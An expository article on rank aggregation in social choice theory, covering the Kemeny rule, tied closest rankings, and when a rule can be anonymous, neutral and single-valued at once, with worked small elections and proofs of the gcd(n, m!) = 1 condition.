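# Anonymity and single-valued output in ranking aggregation: what to do when several rankings are equally close to the votes

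## What does it mean for a ranking to be closest to the votes, and why can several be equally close?

Ranking aggregation means combining several rankings of the same things into one. A hiring committee does this when each member has ranked the applicants and the committee needs a common list, and a search service does it when it merges the results of several engines. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, treats such cases as elections. Each source of a ranking is called a voter, and the things ranked are called alternatives.

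A natural approach is to choose the ranking that disagrees with the votes as little as possible. The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, makes this idea precise. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, call it "maybe the most prominent method" for this task. For some votes, several rankings tie for the least disagreement. Anyone who needs a single ranking then has to pick among them, which can mean treating one voter, or one alternative, differently from the rest.

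### Votes, profiles and tallies

Suppose n voters each submit a strict ranking of m alternatives, which is an order of all the alternatives with no ties. We write abc for the ranking with a first, b second and c last. The number of possible strict rankings is m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for three alternatives and 3,628,800 for ten.

The profile lists which voter submitted which ranking, such as abc from voter 1 and cba from voter 2. The tally records only how many voters submitted each ranking, here one abc and one cba. If the two voters exchange ballots, the profile changes but the tally stays the same. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) calls the tally a histogram.

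### The distance between two rankings

The Kemeny distance between two strict rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. The rankings abc and bca order a and b differently, and also a and c, but both put b above c, so the distance between them is 2. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other. In this example, the first swap turns abc into bac, and the second turns bac into bca. The measure is also called swap distance and Kendall tau, among other names. *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) traces its use back to Gabriel Cramer in 1750.

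Kemeny (1959), in *Mathematics without Numbers*, arrived at this distance, which counts all pairs equally, by listing conditions that a reasonable measure should meet. Counting pairs equally gives a disagreement about who comes first no more weight than one about who comes ninth, though it looks more serious. The conditions require that the measure be a distance in the mathematical sense, that the names of the alternatives not affect it, and that its smallest positive value be 1. Stretches at the top or bottom that two rankings share should make no difference. Finally, if a ranking lies between two others, meaning that it agrees with both of them wherever they agree with each other, the distance between those two should equal the sum of their distances to it. Only one measure meets all these conditions. Can and Storcken later proved that the condition about shared stretches follows from the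 others.

The additivity condition is what rules out extra weight for the top, and their argument for this is short. Suppose a swap of the top two alternatives costs t and a swap of the bottom two costs u. One can get from xyz to zyx by swapping the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair again:

xyz → yxz → yzx → zyx, which costs 2t + u.

One can also start at the bottom:

xyz → xzy → zxy → zyx, which costs t + 2u.

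Every intermediate ranking lies between the two ends, so both sums must equal the distance from xyz to zyx, and t = u. In longer rankings the same argument works for any three neighbouring places. Someone who thinks the top of the list matters more can still build a distance that says so without favouring any alternative by name, but that distance will violate additivity. (Can and Storcken's formula, which also covers rankings with ties, gives each reversed pair a score of 2 rather than 1. This doubles every distance between strict rankings and changes no comparison.)

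### The total distance, and what it depends on

The total distance of a ranking R is the sum of its Kemeny distances to all n votes. A closest ranking, also called a Kemeny ranking or a Kemeny consensus, is one with the smallest total distance.

The definition seems to require comparing R with every ballot, but the total depends on much less. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who place x above y, and suppose R places x above y. Each of the N(y, x) voters who have the pair the other way round adds 1 to the total on account of this pair, and the remaining voters add nothing. Going through the pairs instead of the voters gives

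D(R) = the sum of N(y, x) over all pairs with x above y in R.

The pairwise counts therefore determine the totals and the closest rankings, so two different tallies with the same pairwise counts have the same closest rankings. For example, one voter with abc and one with cba split every pair evenly, and so do one voter with acb and one with bca.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, put the same fact in terms of margins. The margin of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x). If M(R) is the sum of the margins of x over y for all pairs with x above y in R, then

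D(R) = n·m(m − 1)/4 − M(R)/2.

The first term is the same for every ranking, so a ranking has the smallest total distance exactly when it has the largest sum of margins. Finding such a ranking is a special case of the linear ordering problem from operations research, which allows any numbers as pairwise weights. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) uses that connection to study the Kemeny rule. The total for a given ranking is easy to compute, but finding the minimum among all m! rankings is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of alternatives grows.

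In the formula, each pair x, y adds at least the smaller of N(x, y) and N(y, x) to R's distance from the votes. If no pair is evenly split and the majority preferences form a ranking, that ranking adds only the smaller number for every pair. Any other ranking adds the larger number for at least one pair, so the closest ranking is unique. Several rankings can therefore tie for closest only if some pair is evenly split or the majority preferences form a cycle.

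Total distance became the standard choice because of its link with majorities. According to Young and Levenglick, Kemeny had in mind a group of experts seeking a consensus, and he borrowed two kinds of average from statistics without choosing between them. The median minimises the total distance, and the mean minimises the total of the squared distances. Young and Levenglick preferred the median, now called the Kemeny rule, because it respects majorities between neighbours. If a ranking puts y directly above x although most voters prefer x, swapping the two changes only that pair and lowers the total distance, so the ranking wasn't closest.

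### Three small elections

Three profiles on a, b and c are enough to show the different kinds of tie. The first has two voters with opposite rankings, abc and cba. The second, called the Condorcet cycle, has three voters, with rankings abc, bca and cab. The third has five voters, two with abc, two with bca and one with cab. Their pairwise counts are as follows.

| Pair | Opposite voters | Condorcet cycle | Five voters |
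| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a above b – b above a | 1–1 | 2–1 | 3–2 |
| b above c – c above b | 1–1 | 2–1 | 4–1 |
| c above a – a above c | 1–1 | 2–1 | 3–2 |

Of five voters, 2 place b above a, 1 places c above b and 3 place c above a. The ranking abc has the opposite order for each of these pairs, so it has 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 disagreements with the votes. The totals for the other rankings are calculated the same way.

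| Ranking | Opposite voters | Condorcet cycle | Five voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| acb | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| bac | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| bca | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| cab | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| cba | 3 | 5 | 9 |

For the two opposite voters, all six rankings have a total of 3, so they are equally close to the votes. The same happens with more alternatives. If two voters rank ten applicants in opposite orders, they split evenly on all 45 pairs, and all 3,628,800 possible rankings are equally close. Muravyov (2013), who works on measurement, notes that the Kemeny rule can produce considerably more than one optimal ranking.

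In the Condorcet cycle, no pair is evenly split, but one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. Each of the three submitted rankings goes against only one, which gives the smallest possible total distance from the votes, 4.

The five voters have the same circle of majorities with unequal margins. Here abc and bca tie at 6. The ranking cab has total 8, which is worse than the 7 of bac, a ranking that nobody submitted. (So the neighbour test above is necessary but not sufficient: majorities prefer c to a and a to b, cab passes, and it still isn't closest.)

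### Ties that come from symmetry and ties that don't

Two of these ties can be explained without arithmetic, by relabelling the alternatives on every ballot at once. With the opposite voters, swapping a and c turns the ballot abc into cba and the ballot cba into abc. Voter 1 now has voter 2's old ballot, so the profile is different, but the tally is still one abc and one cba. In the Condorcet cycle, replacing a with b, b with c and c with a turns abc into bca, bca into cab and cab into abc, so the tally is again unchanged.

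A tally is symmetric if some renaming of the alternatives that changes at least one name leaves the tally unchanged. A symmetric tally always has at least two closest rankings. Renaming the alternatives in the same way in two rankings doesn't change the distance between them, so the total distance from a ranking R to the votes equals the total distance from the renamed R to the renamed votes. Since the renamed votes have the same tally as the original votes, R and the renamed R have the same total distance to the original votes. They are different rankings, because any alternative whose name changes is replaced by a different one at its place in R. So if R is a closest ranking, the renamed R is another.

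In the Condorcet cycle, the renaming explains all the ties. It takes abc to bca to cab, which have totals of 4 each, and acb to bac to cba, which have totals of 5 each. For the opposite voters, exchanging a and c explains only the ties within three pairs of rankings: abc and cba, acb and cab, and bac and bca. The three pairs also tie with one another because of the even splits.

The five-voter tally has no such symmetry. Only one ranking in it, cab, has a single supporter, so any renaming that preserves the tally must leave cab unchanged, and the only renaming that does this leaves every alternative unchanged. The rankings abc and bca therefore have equal scores, but not because of a symmetry in the tally. *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* explains that when three alternatives form a cycle, the Kemeny rule reverses the majority nearest to a tie. Here two majorities are equally narrow,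 at 3–2. Reversing the one for c over a gives abc, and reversing the one for a over b gives bca.

In the five-voter tally, a method could in principle break the tie by using the different positions of abc and bca relative to the votes. But in the Condorcet cycle, any reason based on the tally for choosing abc becomes an equally good reason for choosing bca once the candidates are renamed.

### Anonymity, neutrality and a single answer

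A rule takes a profile and returns one or more strict rankings. People commonly ask three things of it.

Anonymity means that renaming the voters does not change the outcome. An anonymous rule gives the same answer for any two profiles with the same tally, so someone with a box of unsigned ballots can apply it. A committee needs an anonymous rule if it wants the newest member's ballot to count as much as the chair's. A rule that always returns the chair's ranking is not anonymous.

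Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives renames the outcome in the same way. If σ is the renaming, P the profile and f the rule, then f(σ(P)) = σ(f(P)). This matters to applicants because it keeps their place on the list from depending on the alphabet or on whose file arrived first. A rule that always returns alphabetical order is anonymous but not neutral. Some institutions deliberately give up neutrality, for instance by keeping the status quo when a vote is tied. Xia reports that social choice theorists widely regard anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands".

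The remaining requirement is that the rule be single-valued, meaning that it returns exactly one strict ranking for every profile. A set-valued rule may return several. Single-valued rules are also called resolute, and set-valued rules irresolute. People usually want one ranking because somebody has to act on it. *The Unavailable Candidate Model* (Lu and Boutilier, 2010) gives the example of a committee that has interviewed several people for one job. Any of them may take another offer, and the committee can't know in advance who will still be free. If it agrees on a ranking beforehand, it can offer the job to the highest-ranked person who is still available. The paper also mentions the matching programme that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, which requires each hospital to submit a ranking of candidates, even when the hospital's committee is divided.

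They are otherwise rather sceptical about consensus rankings, and ask why a group that only wants a winner should minimise disagreements over the entire list. That's a fair question, and it limits the problem of ties to cases where the full order matters, such as hiring. Suppose three committee members submit abc, bca and cab. These are also the three closest rankings, and each puts a different applicant first, so the choice among them has consequences. If the committee adopts abc and b then takes another job, a stands ahead of c on the list, although two of the three members prefer c. Adopting bca or cab would create the same problem for another pair of applicants.

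The Kemeny rule, defined as returning all closest rankings, is anonymous because the total distance depends only on the tally. It is also neutral, because renaming the alternatives in both the votes and a candidate ranking leaves the total unchanged, so the closest rankings are renamed in the same way. It isn't single-valued, as all three example profiles show. Young and Levenglick define the rule this way. Eberl and Lederer use the same name for a rule that returns one ranking, breaking ties with a fixed order of the alternatives. Their rule is anonymous and single-valued but not neutral. With the opposite voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, it returns abc. Exchanging a and c in the votes leaves the tally unchanged, so the rule returns abc again, but neutrality requires cba. No method of picking one ranking at that tally satisfies both anonymity and neutrality.

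### The other meaning of "anonymity"

In writing on tournaments, "anonymity" often refers to the alternatives. A tournament here is a record of who beat whom, so the alternatives are the players, and there may be no voters. Many authors use "anonymity" for the requirement that relabelling the players relabels the ranking accordingly, which in voting terms is neutrality. Csató (2015), in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, notes this and lists three earlier papers that used the word this way, by Bouyssou, by Slutzki and Volij, and by González-Díaz and colleagues. Other work on tournaments keeps the voting terms. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (2017) applies neutrality to the labels of the players and anonymity to the numbering of the rounds, so that a round corresponds to a voter.

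*Rankings for Bipartite Tournaments via Chain Editing* (Singleton and Booth, 2021) proves that a certain class of closest-structure methods always violates anonymity. This means anonymity of players, and a reader who misses the switch can easily misread the theorem. The tournaments have two sides, for example students and exam questions, where a student beats a question by answering it correctly. In the ideal case the results are nested, so that a stronger student correctly answers every question a weaker one does. When the results aren't nested, the method changes as few of them as possible to make them nested, then takes the rankings from the changed results.

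Singleton and Booth's counterexample has two students and two questions. Student 1 answers only question 1, and student 2 answers only question 2. Swapping both the students and the questions gives the same record, so a method that ignores labels has to rank the two students equally. But changing any one of the four results makes the record nested. Two of these changes put student 1 ahead, and the other two put student 2 ahead. Singleton and Booth observe that the set of all closest nested records has the expected symmetry, and that anonymity fails only when the method chooses one of them.

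## When do anonymity and a single ranking conflict?

Singleton and Booth's result concerns the names of the players, not the voters. For any number of voters and alternatives, some anonymous rule always returns exactly one closest ranking. One such rule lists all m! strict rankings before the vote, then returns the closest ranking that comes first on the list. The list doesn't depend on who votes, and the set of closest rankings depends only on the tally, so exchanging ballots changes nothing. With three alternatives and the list in dictionary order, this rule returns abc for the two opposite voters, for the Condorcet cycle and for the five voters.

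With two alternatives, one such device is to keep the status quo when the vote is tied. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of legislatures that decide by simple majority.

Using the fixed list violates neutrality, as alphabetical tie-breaking did with the two opposite voters. Some applications don't need neutrality. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) mentions merging results from several search engines, where outside restrictions already prevent the rule from being neutral.

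A group can also keep neutrality and give up anonymity, for instance by letting the chair choose among the closest rankings. The group can make this choice mechanically from the chair's ballot by keeping the closest rankings whose top alternative the chair likes best, then comparing second places, and so on. *Symmetry groups for social preference functions* (Bubboloni and Nardi, 2023) describes both options, with either a president or a preset ranking of the alternatives breaking the ties. A group that wants a single ranking can keep either property, and the conflict arises only when it wants both.

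### Two voters and two alternatives

The smallest case, which Xia uses to introduce the subject, has two alternatives and two voters with opposite rankings, ab and ba. If an anonymous, neutral rule returns ab, then after a and b are swapped in both votes, neutrality requires ba. But the swap only makes the voters trade rankings, so anonymity requires ab again. The same contradiction arises if the rule first returns ba.

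Adding a third voter removes the problem, because ab and ba can no longer have equal support. Majority rule then satisfies anonymity and neutrality and always returns one ranking, as it does for every odd number of voters. Bubboloni and Nardi illustrate this with a majority rule that favours one particular alternative when support is equal. The rule is neutral when the number of voters is odd, because support is then never equal, but not when the number is even.

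Once there are three alternatives, an odd number of voters is not enough. The Condorcet cycle has three voters and a symmetric tally.

### The exact condition

Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules*, settled the question for all numbers of voters and alternatives. An anonymous, neutral, single-valued ranking rule exists if and only if

gcd(n, m!) = 1,

where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both. The prime factors of m! are exactly the primes up to m, so the condition means that every prime factor of n is greater than m. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, state it in this second form. Five voters can have such a rule for two, three or four alternatives, but not for five. Nine voters can have one only for two alternatives,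 because 3 divides 9. An even number of voters can never have one.

We assume here that every voter submits a complete strict ranking and that the rule has to work for only one fixed number of voters.

A renaming that moves at least one alternative changes every strict ranking. Both halves of the proof use this fact, which also explained why symmetric tallies produce ties.

Suppose first that the condition fails, so some prime p no greater than m divides n. Take p of the alternatives and form p rankings by rotating them at the top, with the remaining alternatives below in a fixed order. For p = 3 and m = 5 these are

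abcde, bcade, cabde.

Suppose n/p voters submit each of the p rankings. Renaming each rotating alternative to the next (here a to b, b to c and c to a) turns each ranking into the next and the last into the first. All have equal support, so the tally stays the same. If a rule returns R for this tally, anonymity requires it to return R again after the renaming, but neutrality requires it to return the renamed R. These are different rankings, so a rule that returns a single ranking can't satisfy both conditions. The two-voter proof is the case p = m = 2.

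Now suppose the condition holds. The first step is to show that no tally is symmetric. Assume that a renaming σ moves some alternative but leaves a tally unchanged. Repeating σ eventually gives every alternative its own name back. Let q be the smallest number of repetitions that does this, and consider a ranking R from one of the ballots together with its renamed versions

R, σ(R), σ²(R), …, σ^(q−1)(R).

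These q rankings are all different. If two of them coincided, then fewer than q repetitions of σ would leave a strict ranking unchanged while still moving an alternative, which the fact above rules out. The q rankings have equally many supporters, because σ preserves the tally. The rankings on the ballots therefore fall into groups of q with equal support, so q divides n. σ moves the alternatives round in circles, each with at most m members, and q is the least common multiple of the sizes of those circles. Every prime factor of q is therefore at most m. Since q is greater than 1 and divides n, n has a prime factor no greater than m, which contradicts the condition.

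The second step constructs a rule. Two tallies belong to the same family if renaming the alternatives turns one into the other. From each family, we choose one tally T and assign it any strict ranking R. Every other tally in the family is σ(T) for some renaming σ, and the rule assigns it σ(R). This would be ambiguous only if two different renamings turned T into the same tally. Applying one and then undoing the other would leave T unchanged while moving an alternative, and no tally allows that. The rule is anonymous because it depends only on the tally, and neutral because renaming the alternatives in a tally renames them in the same way in the outcome.

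Xia slightly misstates this result in the introduction, writing that the conflict occurs exactly when m is greater than the smallest divisor of n above 1. The correct condition, given in the general theorem later in the paper, is that m is at least that divisor. With two voters and two alternatives, m equals the divisor, and Xia's short proof shows that the conflict occurs.

### Can the single ranking also be a closest one?

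The construction allows any choice of R, so it doesn't yet guarantee a good outcome. If R is a closest ranking for T, though, then σ(R) is a closest ranking for σ(T), because renaming preserves distances. A group that picks a closest ranking for one tally in each family therefore gets a single-valued version of the Kemeny rule that is still anonymous and neutral. Bubboloni and Gori (2019) prove more generally, in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, that any anonymous and neutral set-valued ranking rule has a single-valued version with both properties exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1.

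With five voters and three alternatives, there are 252 possible tallies. Renaming the alternatives always changes the tally, so the tallies form 42 families of six. An anonymous, neutral, single-valued rule can choose any of the six rankings for one tally in each family, and neutrality then fixes its choice for the other five. There are therefore 6^42 such rules, or about 5 × 10^32, but very few of them always return a closest ranking. With an odd number of voters, no pair splits evenly, so several rankings can be equally close only when the majorities form a cycle. Cycles occur in only two of the 42 families, so the closest ranking is unique in the other 40.

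The earlier five-voter tally, where abc and bca tie, belongs to one of these families. In the other family, a typical tally has two voters for abc and one each for bca, cab and cba. All three majorities in its cycle are 3–2, and the rankings abc, bca and cab tie at a total distance of 7. The first family allows two options and the second allows three, so exactly 2 × 3 = 6 rules remain. A committee of five that ranks three applicants can therefore treat its members alike, treat the applicants alike, and always adopt one closest ranking. It must still choose one of the six rules, and anonymity and neutrality don't determine which.

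Going through families quickly becomes unwieldy. With five voters, adding a fourth alternative raises the number of families from 42 to 4,095. Athanasoglou and colleagues give an explicit rule that avoids listing them, though it isn't designed to choose a ranking close to the votes. To fill first place, the rule removes the alternative that the most voters rank last, or all such alternatives if several tie. It then recounts last places among those that remain and repeats the removal until one alternative is left, which takes first place. The rule fills second place in the same way, starting again with all the other alternatives.

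The procedure can get stuck only if all k remaining alternatives have the same number of last places. Then k would divide n, which the gcd condition rules out for any k from 2 to m. For the five voters with ballots abc, abc, bca, bca and cab, alternatives a and c have two last places each and b has one. Both a and c drop out, so b comes first. Three of the five voters prefer c to a, so c comes second, and the result is bca, one of the two closest rankings.

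The procedure can also return a ranking that isn't among the closest to the votes. Suppose two voters submit acb, one submits abc and two submit cba. Three of the five voters put a first, so a majority prefers a to each of the others, and acb is the only closest ranking, with a total distance of 5. But a and b have two last places each, against one for c, so the procedure eliminates both and puts c first. It returns cab, which has a total distance of 6. The rule treats the names equally, but it ranks c above a even though a majority prefers a to c.

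A committee may also want a guarantee that large majorities always prevail, meaning that the final ranking puts x above y whenever at least ν voters do. For n voters and m alternatives, an anonymous, neutral, single-valued rule with this guarantee exists if and only if gcd(n, m!) = 1 and ν > n(m − 1)/m (Bubboloni and Gori 2015). The condition on ν is needed even without anonymity or neutrality, because with a lower threshold the majorities that must prevail can form a cycle, and then no ranking respects all of them. With five voters and three alternatives, such a rule can guarantee that majorities of four prevail, but not majorities of three.

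### How many groups satisfy the condition?

With m alternatives, the long-run share of voter numbers that satisfy the condition is the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p up to m. This share is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for three alternatives, 4/15 for five, 8/35 (about 23%) for ten, and about 12% for a hundred.

*Symmetric majority rules* (2015) describes the condition as "rarely satisfied in concrete situations". That seems a little strong for three alternatives and a large electorate, since a third of all numbers satisfy it, but it is fair for small committees. No number of voters from 2 to m satisfies the condition, because any such number has a prime factor no greater than m. A committee ranking ten applicants needs at least 11 members, and the next sizes that work are 13, 17, 19 and 23. Every size that works is odd, so if one member is absent, the number of ballots is even and no such rule is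 possible.

Even when the condition fails, the family construction still works at tallies that aren't symmetric. With six voters, for example, no single-valued rule is fully anonymous and neutral, but the contradiction arises only at symmetric tallies.

### Choosing one winner instead

If a group wants only a winner, some symmetric tallies no longer cause a conflict, because a renaming may leave one alternative unchanged and the group can elect that one. By a condition the economist Hervé Moulin gave in 1983, an anonymous, neutral rule that always elects one winner exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a full proof, which uses the symmetries of a tally much as the proof of the ranking theorem does.

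Suppose m is such a sum. Arrange the alternatives in circles whose sizes are the divisors in the sum, and let the renaming σ move every alternative one step round its circle. Let q be the least common multiple of the circle sizes, which is the number of times σ must be applied to return every alternative to its starting place. Each size divides n, so q does too. Take any ranking R, and let n/q voters submit each of R, σ(R), and so on up to σ^(q−1)(R). Applying σ to every ballot leaves the tally unchanged but moves every alternative. If the rule elects x, anonymity and neutrality together therefore require it to elect σ(x), which is a different alternative. For two voters and four alternatives, the sum 2 + 2 gives the ballots abcd and badc, and σ exchanges a with b and c with d.

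For the converse, take a tally that admits no winner, meaning that for every alternative, some renaming preserves the tally but moves that alternative. Let g be the number of renamings that preserve the tally, including the one that changes nothing. As before, the ballots fall into groups of g equally supported rankings, so g divides n. Now group the alternatives so that x and y are together if one of these g renamings turns x into y. Each group has at least two members, and its size divides g because equally many of the g renamings turn x into each member of its group. So m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. If m is not such a sum, every tally has at least one alternative that every renaming preserving the tally leaves in place. A rule can elect that alternative and extend the choice to the other tallies in the family by renaming.

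The two conditions can give very different answers for the same group.

| Voters | Numbers of alternatives with a ranking rule | Numbers of alternatives with a winner rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none | all odd numbers |
| 3 | 2 | all except multiples of 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | all except multiples of 5 |
| 6 | none | none |
| 15 | 2 | 2, 4, 7 |

Some of the additional winner rules are of little use. With three voters and four alternatives, a winner rule exists, because the only divisor of 3 greater than 1 is 3 itself, and 4 is not a multiple of 3. Suppose the ballots are

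abcd, bcad, cabd.

Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a turns each ballot into another voter's ballot, so the tally stays the same. Only d keeps its name, so an anonymous, neutral rule that elects one winner must elect d, even though all three voters rank d last.

Moulin also considered efficient rules, which never elect an alternative if every voter prefers the same other one. With this requirement, the condition is again gcd(n, m!) = 1. It is necessary because, in the tally that rotates p alternatives above all the rest, none of the rotating alternatives can win, and efficiency rules out the others because every voter ranks them below the rotating ones. If the condition holds, no tally is symmetric, so a group can choose any alternative for one tally in each family, and an alternative that some voter ranks first is always an efficient choice. Bubboloni and Gori's 2019 paper reports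 a 2015 result by Campbell and Kelly that when there are more alternatives than voters, any anonymous, neutral rule that elects one winner has even worse defects than inefficiency.

Bubboloni and Nardi distinguish the two versions of Moulin's result, but other papers confuse them. Athanasoglou and colleagues write that the winner condition (m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1) implies the ranking condition (all prime factors of n are greater than m), and that the converse fails. This is backwards. With three voters and four alternatives, the winner condition holds but the ranking condition does not. The converse is true because if all prime factors of n are greater than m, so is every divisor of n above 1, and no such divisor can be part of a sum that equals m. Athanasoglou and colleagues still correctly conclude that the conflict is more severe for rankings than for winners.

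### Ballots that aren't complete rankings

The arithmetic depends heavily on what voters write on their ballots. Bubboloni and Gori explain in the 2015 paper why they admit only complete strict rankings. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, each voter names only a favourite, and all name the same one. Exchanging two of the other alternatives changes no ballot, so a neutral rule cannot rank one above the other, however many voters there are. If voters may rank alternatives equally, the problem arises with only two alternatives, since everyone may tie them.

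Electing a single winner doesn't avoid the problem in general. Xia applies a broader version of the theorem to the 2021 Democratic mayoral primary in New York City, which had 13 candidates and let each voter rank up to five. Under those conditions, the conflict exists whenever there are at least 85 voters.

Suppose a million voters each name just one of 13 candidates, and seven candidates get 76,924 votes each while the other six get 76,922 each. If the seven leaders are arranged in one circle and the other six in another, replacing each candidate with the next in the circle changes every name but leaves the tally unchanged. With complete rankings, 7 and 6 would both have to divide the number of voters, and 7 does not divide a million. The number of single-name ballots only has to be the sum of a multiple of 7 and a multiple of 6, as every number from 30 upwards is. Such an exact split is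 extremely unlikely in a real primary, but a rule must still specify an outcome for it.

### Breaking ties between players

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) removes voters from the problem. A tie-breaking rule takes a set of standings, which may contain ties, and a record of anything else the organisers may consult, such as match results or ballots. The only assumption about the record is that renaming the players also renames them in the record. The rule must return a strict ranking that never reverses the order in the standings. Feys uses "anonymous" in the tournament sense, which is called neutrality in voting theory. An input is symmetric if some renaming moves a player but leaves both the standings and the record unchanged.

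Feys's Theorem A states that if at least one possible input is symmetric, no anonymous strict tie-breaking rule exists. The proof uses the same fact as the ranking theorem but derives it differently. Let σ be a renaming that preserves the input, and suppose the rule returns the ranking L. By anonymity, σ must leave L unchanged. Suppose σ moves the player x and L puts x above σ(x). Since σ leaves L unchanged, L also puts σ(x) above σ²(x), then σ²(x) above σ³(x), and so on. The sequence eventually returns to x, so L would put x above x, which is impossible. If L puts σ(x) above x, the same argument works in the other direction.

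This can happen in a football league. Suppose three teams finish level at the top, with identical results against every other team. The first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each by two goals. Rotating the three teams' names leaves the whole record unchanged, so no formula based on goals or head-to-head results can separate them. Feys notes that leagues in this position turn to something outside the match record, such as drawing lots.

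Feys presents the theorem as stronger than the earlier results on voting because it leaves "no possibility of escape via favorable arithmetic". This is true for any input space that contains a symmetric input, but in elections, whether the space contains one depends on the arithmetic.

Feys argues that symmetric inputs are common by pointing to records that no renaming changes. For elections, the example is an empty record, with no votes cast. This is an obstacle for a rule that must also cover that case, but it doesn't show a conflict for a rule for exactly five voters. Bubboloni and Gori's arithmetic gives the same result for the empty election if extended to n = 0. Every whole number divides 0, so gcd(0, m!) = m!, which is greater than 1 whenever there are at least two alternatives.

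For a fixed positive number of complete strict ballots, the two theorems also agree. If n and m! have a common prime factor, the rotating ballots form a symmetric tally, and the input is symmetric when all the alternatives are level in the standings. Theorem A then rules out an anonymous strict tie-breaking rule. If n and m! have no common prime factor, no tally is symmetric, and adding standings cannot create a symmetry. Theorem A therefore doesn't apply, and the family construction gives such a rule. With five voters and three alternatives, the six single-valued versions of the Kemeny rule are all examples.

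Feys's voting example allows ties on the ballots and leaves the number of voters open. Either condition is enough to rule out the arithmetical way of avoiding the conflict. The open number is the more realistic assumption for a public election, because legislators write the rule before anyone knows the turnout. A single rule for every turnout has to cover two voters with opposite rankings, where the conflict is unavoidable. The arithmetical solution is still available to a body of fixed size whose members must all submit complete strict rankings.

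Feys also gives gcd(n, m!) = 1 as Moulin's condition for electing a single winner, but omits the efficiency requirement. Without that requirement, the case of three voters and four alternatives is again a counterexample. This slip is in the discussion of earlier work and doesn't affect Theorem A.

In sports the condition is much easier to meet, and it doesn't require an unusual case like an empty election. If every match in a league can end in a goalless draw, a whole season can consist of such draws, and renaming the teams doesn't change that record. Forbidding draws helps only when there are two players, because the winner of their match then ranks first. With three or more, if the league records only wins and losses, three players can beat one another in a circle and have the same results against everyone else.

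## Can the rule return all the closest rankings, or one ranking with ties?

The conflict arises only for rules that must return one strict ranking. At the Condorcet cycle, a rule can instead return abc, bca and cab together, or return one ranking with all three alternatives tied. Rotating the names of the alternatives changes neither answer, so both options preserve anonymity and neutrality. They differ in how close the answer is to the votes.

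### The set of all closest rankings

The main argument for returning the whole set is a theorem that Young and Levenglick proved for rules covering groups of every size. The Kemeny rule, with all closest rankings as its output, is the only rule with these properties:

- Neutrality.
- Reinforcement, which they call consistency. If two separate groups of voters have some selected rankings in common, the combined group selects exactly those.
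- A Condorcet condition. If a majority prefers x to y, the rule never selects a ranking with y directly above x. If x and y are evenly split, the rule selects a ranking with x directly above y if and only if it also selects the one that swaps them.

The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement because the total distance to the combined votes is the sum of the two groups' totals. If a ranking minimises both totals, it also minimises the sum, and any ranking that doesn't minimise both has a larger sum. The Condorcet condition holds because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the total distance by exactly the margin between them.

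No single-valued rule can satisfy the part about even splits. For the two voters who rank abc and cba, every pair is evenly split. A rule that selects abc must therefore also select bac and acb and, by further swaps, all six rankings.

Anonymity is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Let P and Q be separate groups of voters with the same margins, and let Z be a third group whose ballots are those of P turned upside down. In P and Z combined, every pair is evenly split, so the rule selects all m! rankings. The same is true of Q and Z combined. Now put all three groups together. Reinforcement applied to P on one side and Q with Z on the other gives the rankings selected for P. Applied to Q on one side and P with Z on the other, it gives the rankings selected for Q. The two selections are therefore equal, and the rule can depend only on the margins. (If P and Q share voters,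 one can compare each of them with a new group that has the same margins.)

The properties determine an outcome for the five voters, two with abc, two with bca and one with cab, without any measurement of distance. These voters consist of a Condorcet cycle (abc, bca and cab) and a pair with ballots abc and bca.

In the cycle, acb, bac and cba each put some alternative directly above one that a majority prefers to it, so the rule can't select them. It must select at least one of abc, bca and cab, and rotating the names shows that it also selects the other two. In the pair, both voters prefer b to c, and a is evenly split with each of them. The rule can't select acb or cba, because they put c directly above b. It can't select cab either, because swapping the evenly split neighbours a and c turns cab into acb. Similar swaps connect abc, bac and bca, so the rule selects all three. The rankings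 selected for both the cycle and the pair are abc and bca, which are the two closest rankings for the five voters.

For more alternatives, the proof uses convex geometry and also gives a slightly stronger result. Suppose we weaken the Condorcet condition to cover only the case where the votes are evenly split between one alternative and each of the others. The rule must then let that alternative swap places with any neighbour. Only three neutral rules with reinforcement satisfy this weaker condition: the Kemeny rule, the reversed Kemeny rule, and the rule that always returns every ranking.

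The theorem depends on the output being rankings, and Young and Levenglick prove that nothing similar is possible for winners. Suppose a rule returns a set of winners, and returns exactly the alternatives that lose to no other whenever there are any. For the Condorcet cycle, it must return at least one alternative, say a. Add seven voters to the cycle's three, four with acb and three with cab. Among the seven, a beats both others and wins alone, so reinforcement makes a the only winner for all ten voters. But the ten split 5–5 between a and c, and both beat b, so the rule must return a and c. (If the rule returns b or c for the cycle, the same argument works with the names rotated.) This contradiction doesn't arise for rankings because the seven voters' closest ranking, acb, isn't one of the three closest to the cycle, so reinforcement doesn't apply.

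### The cost of returning a set

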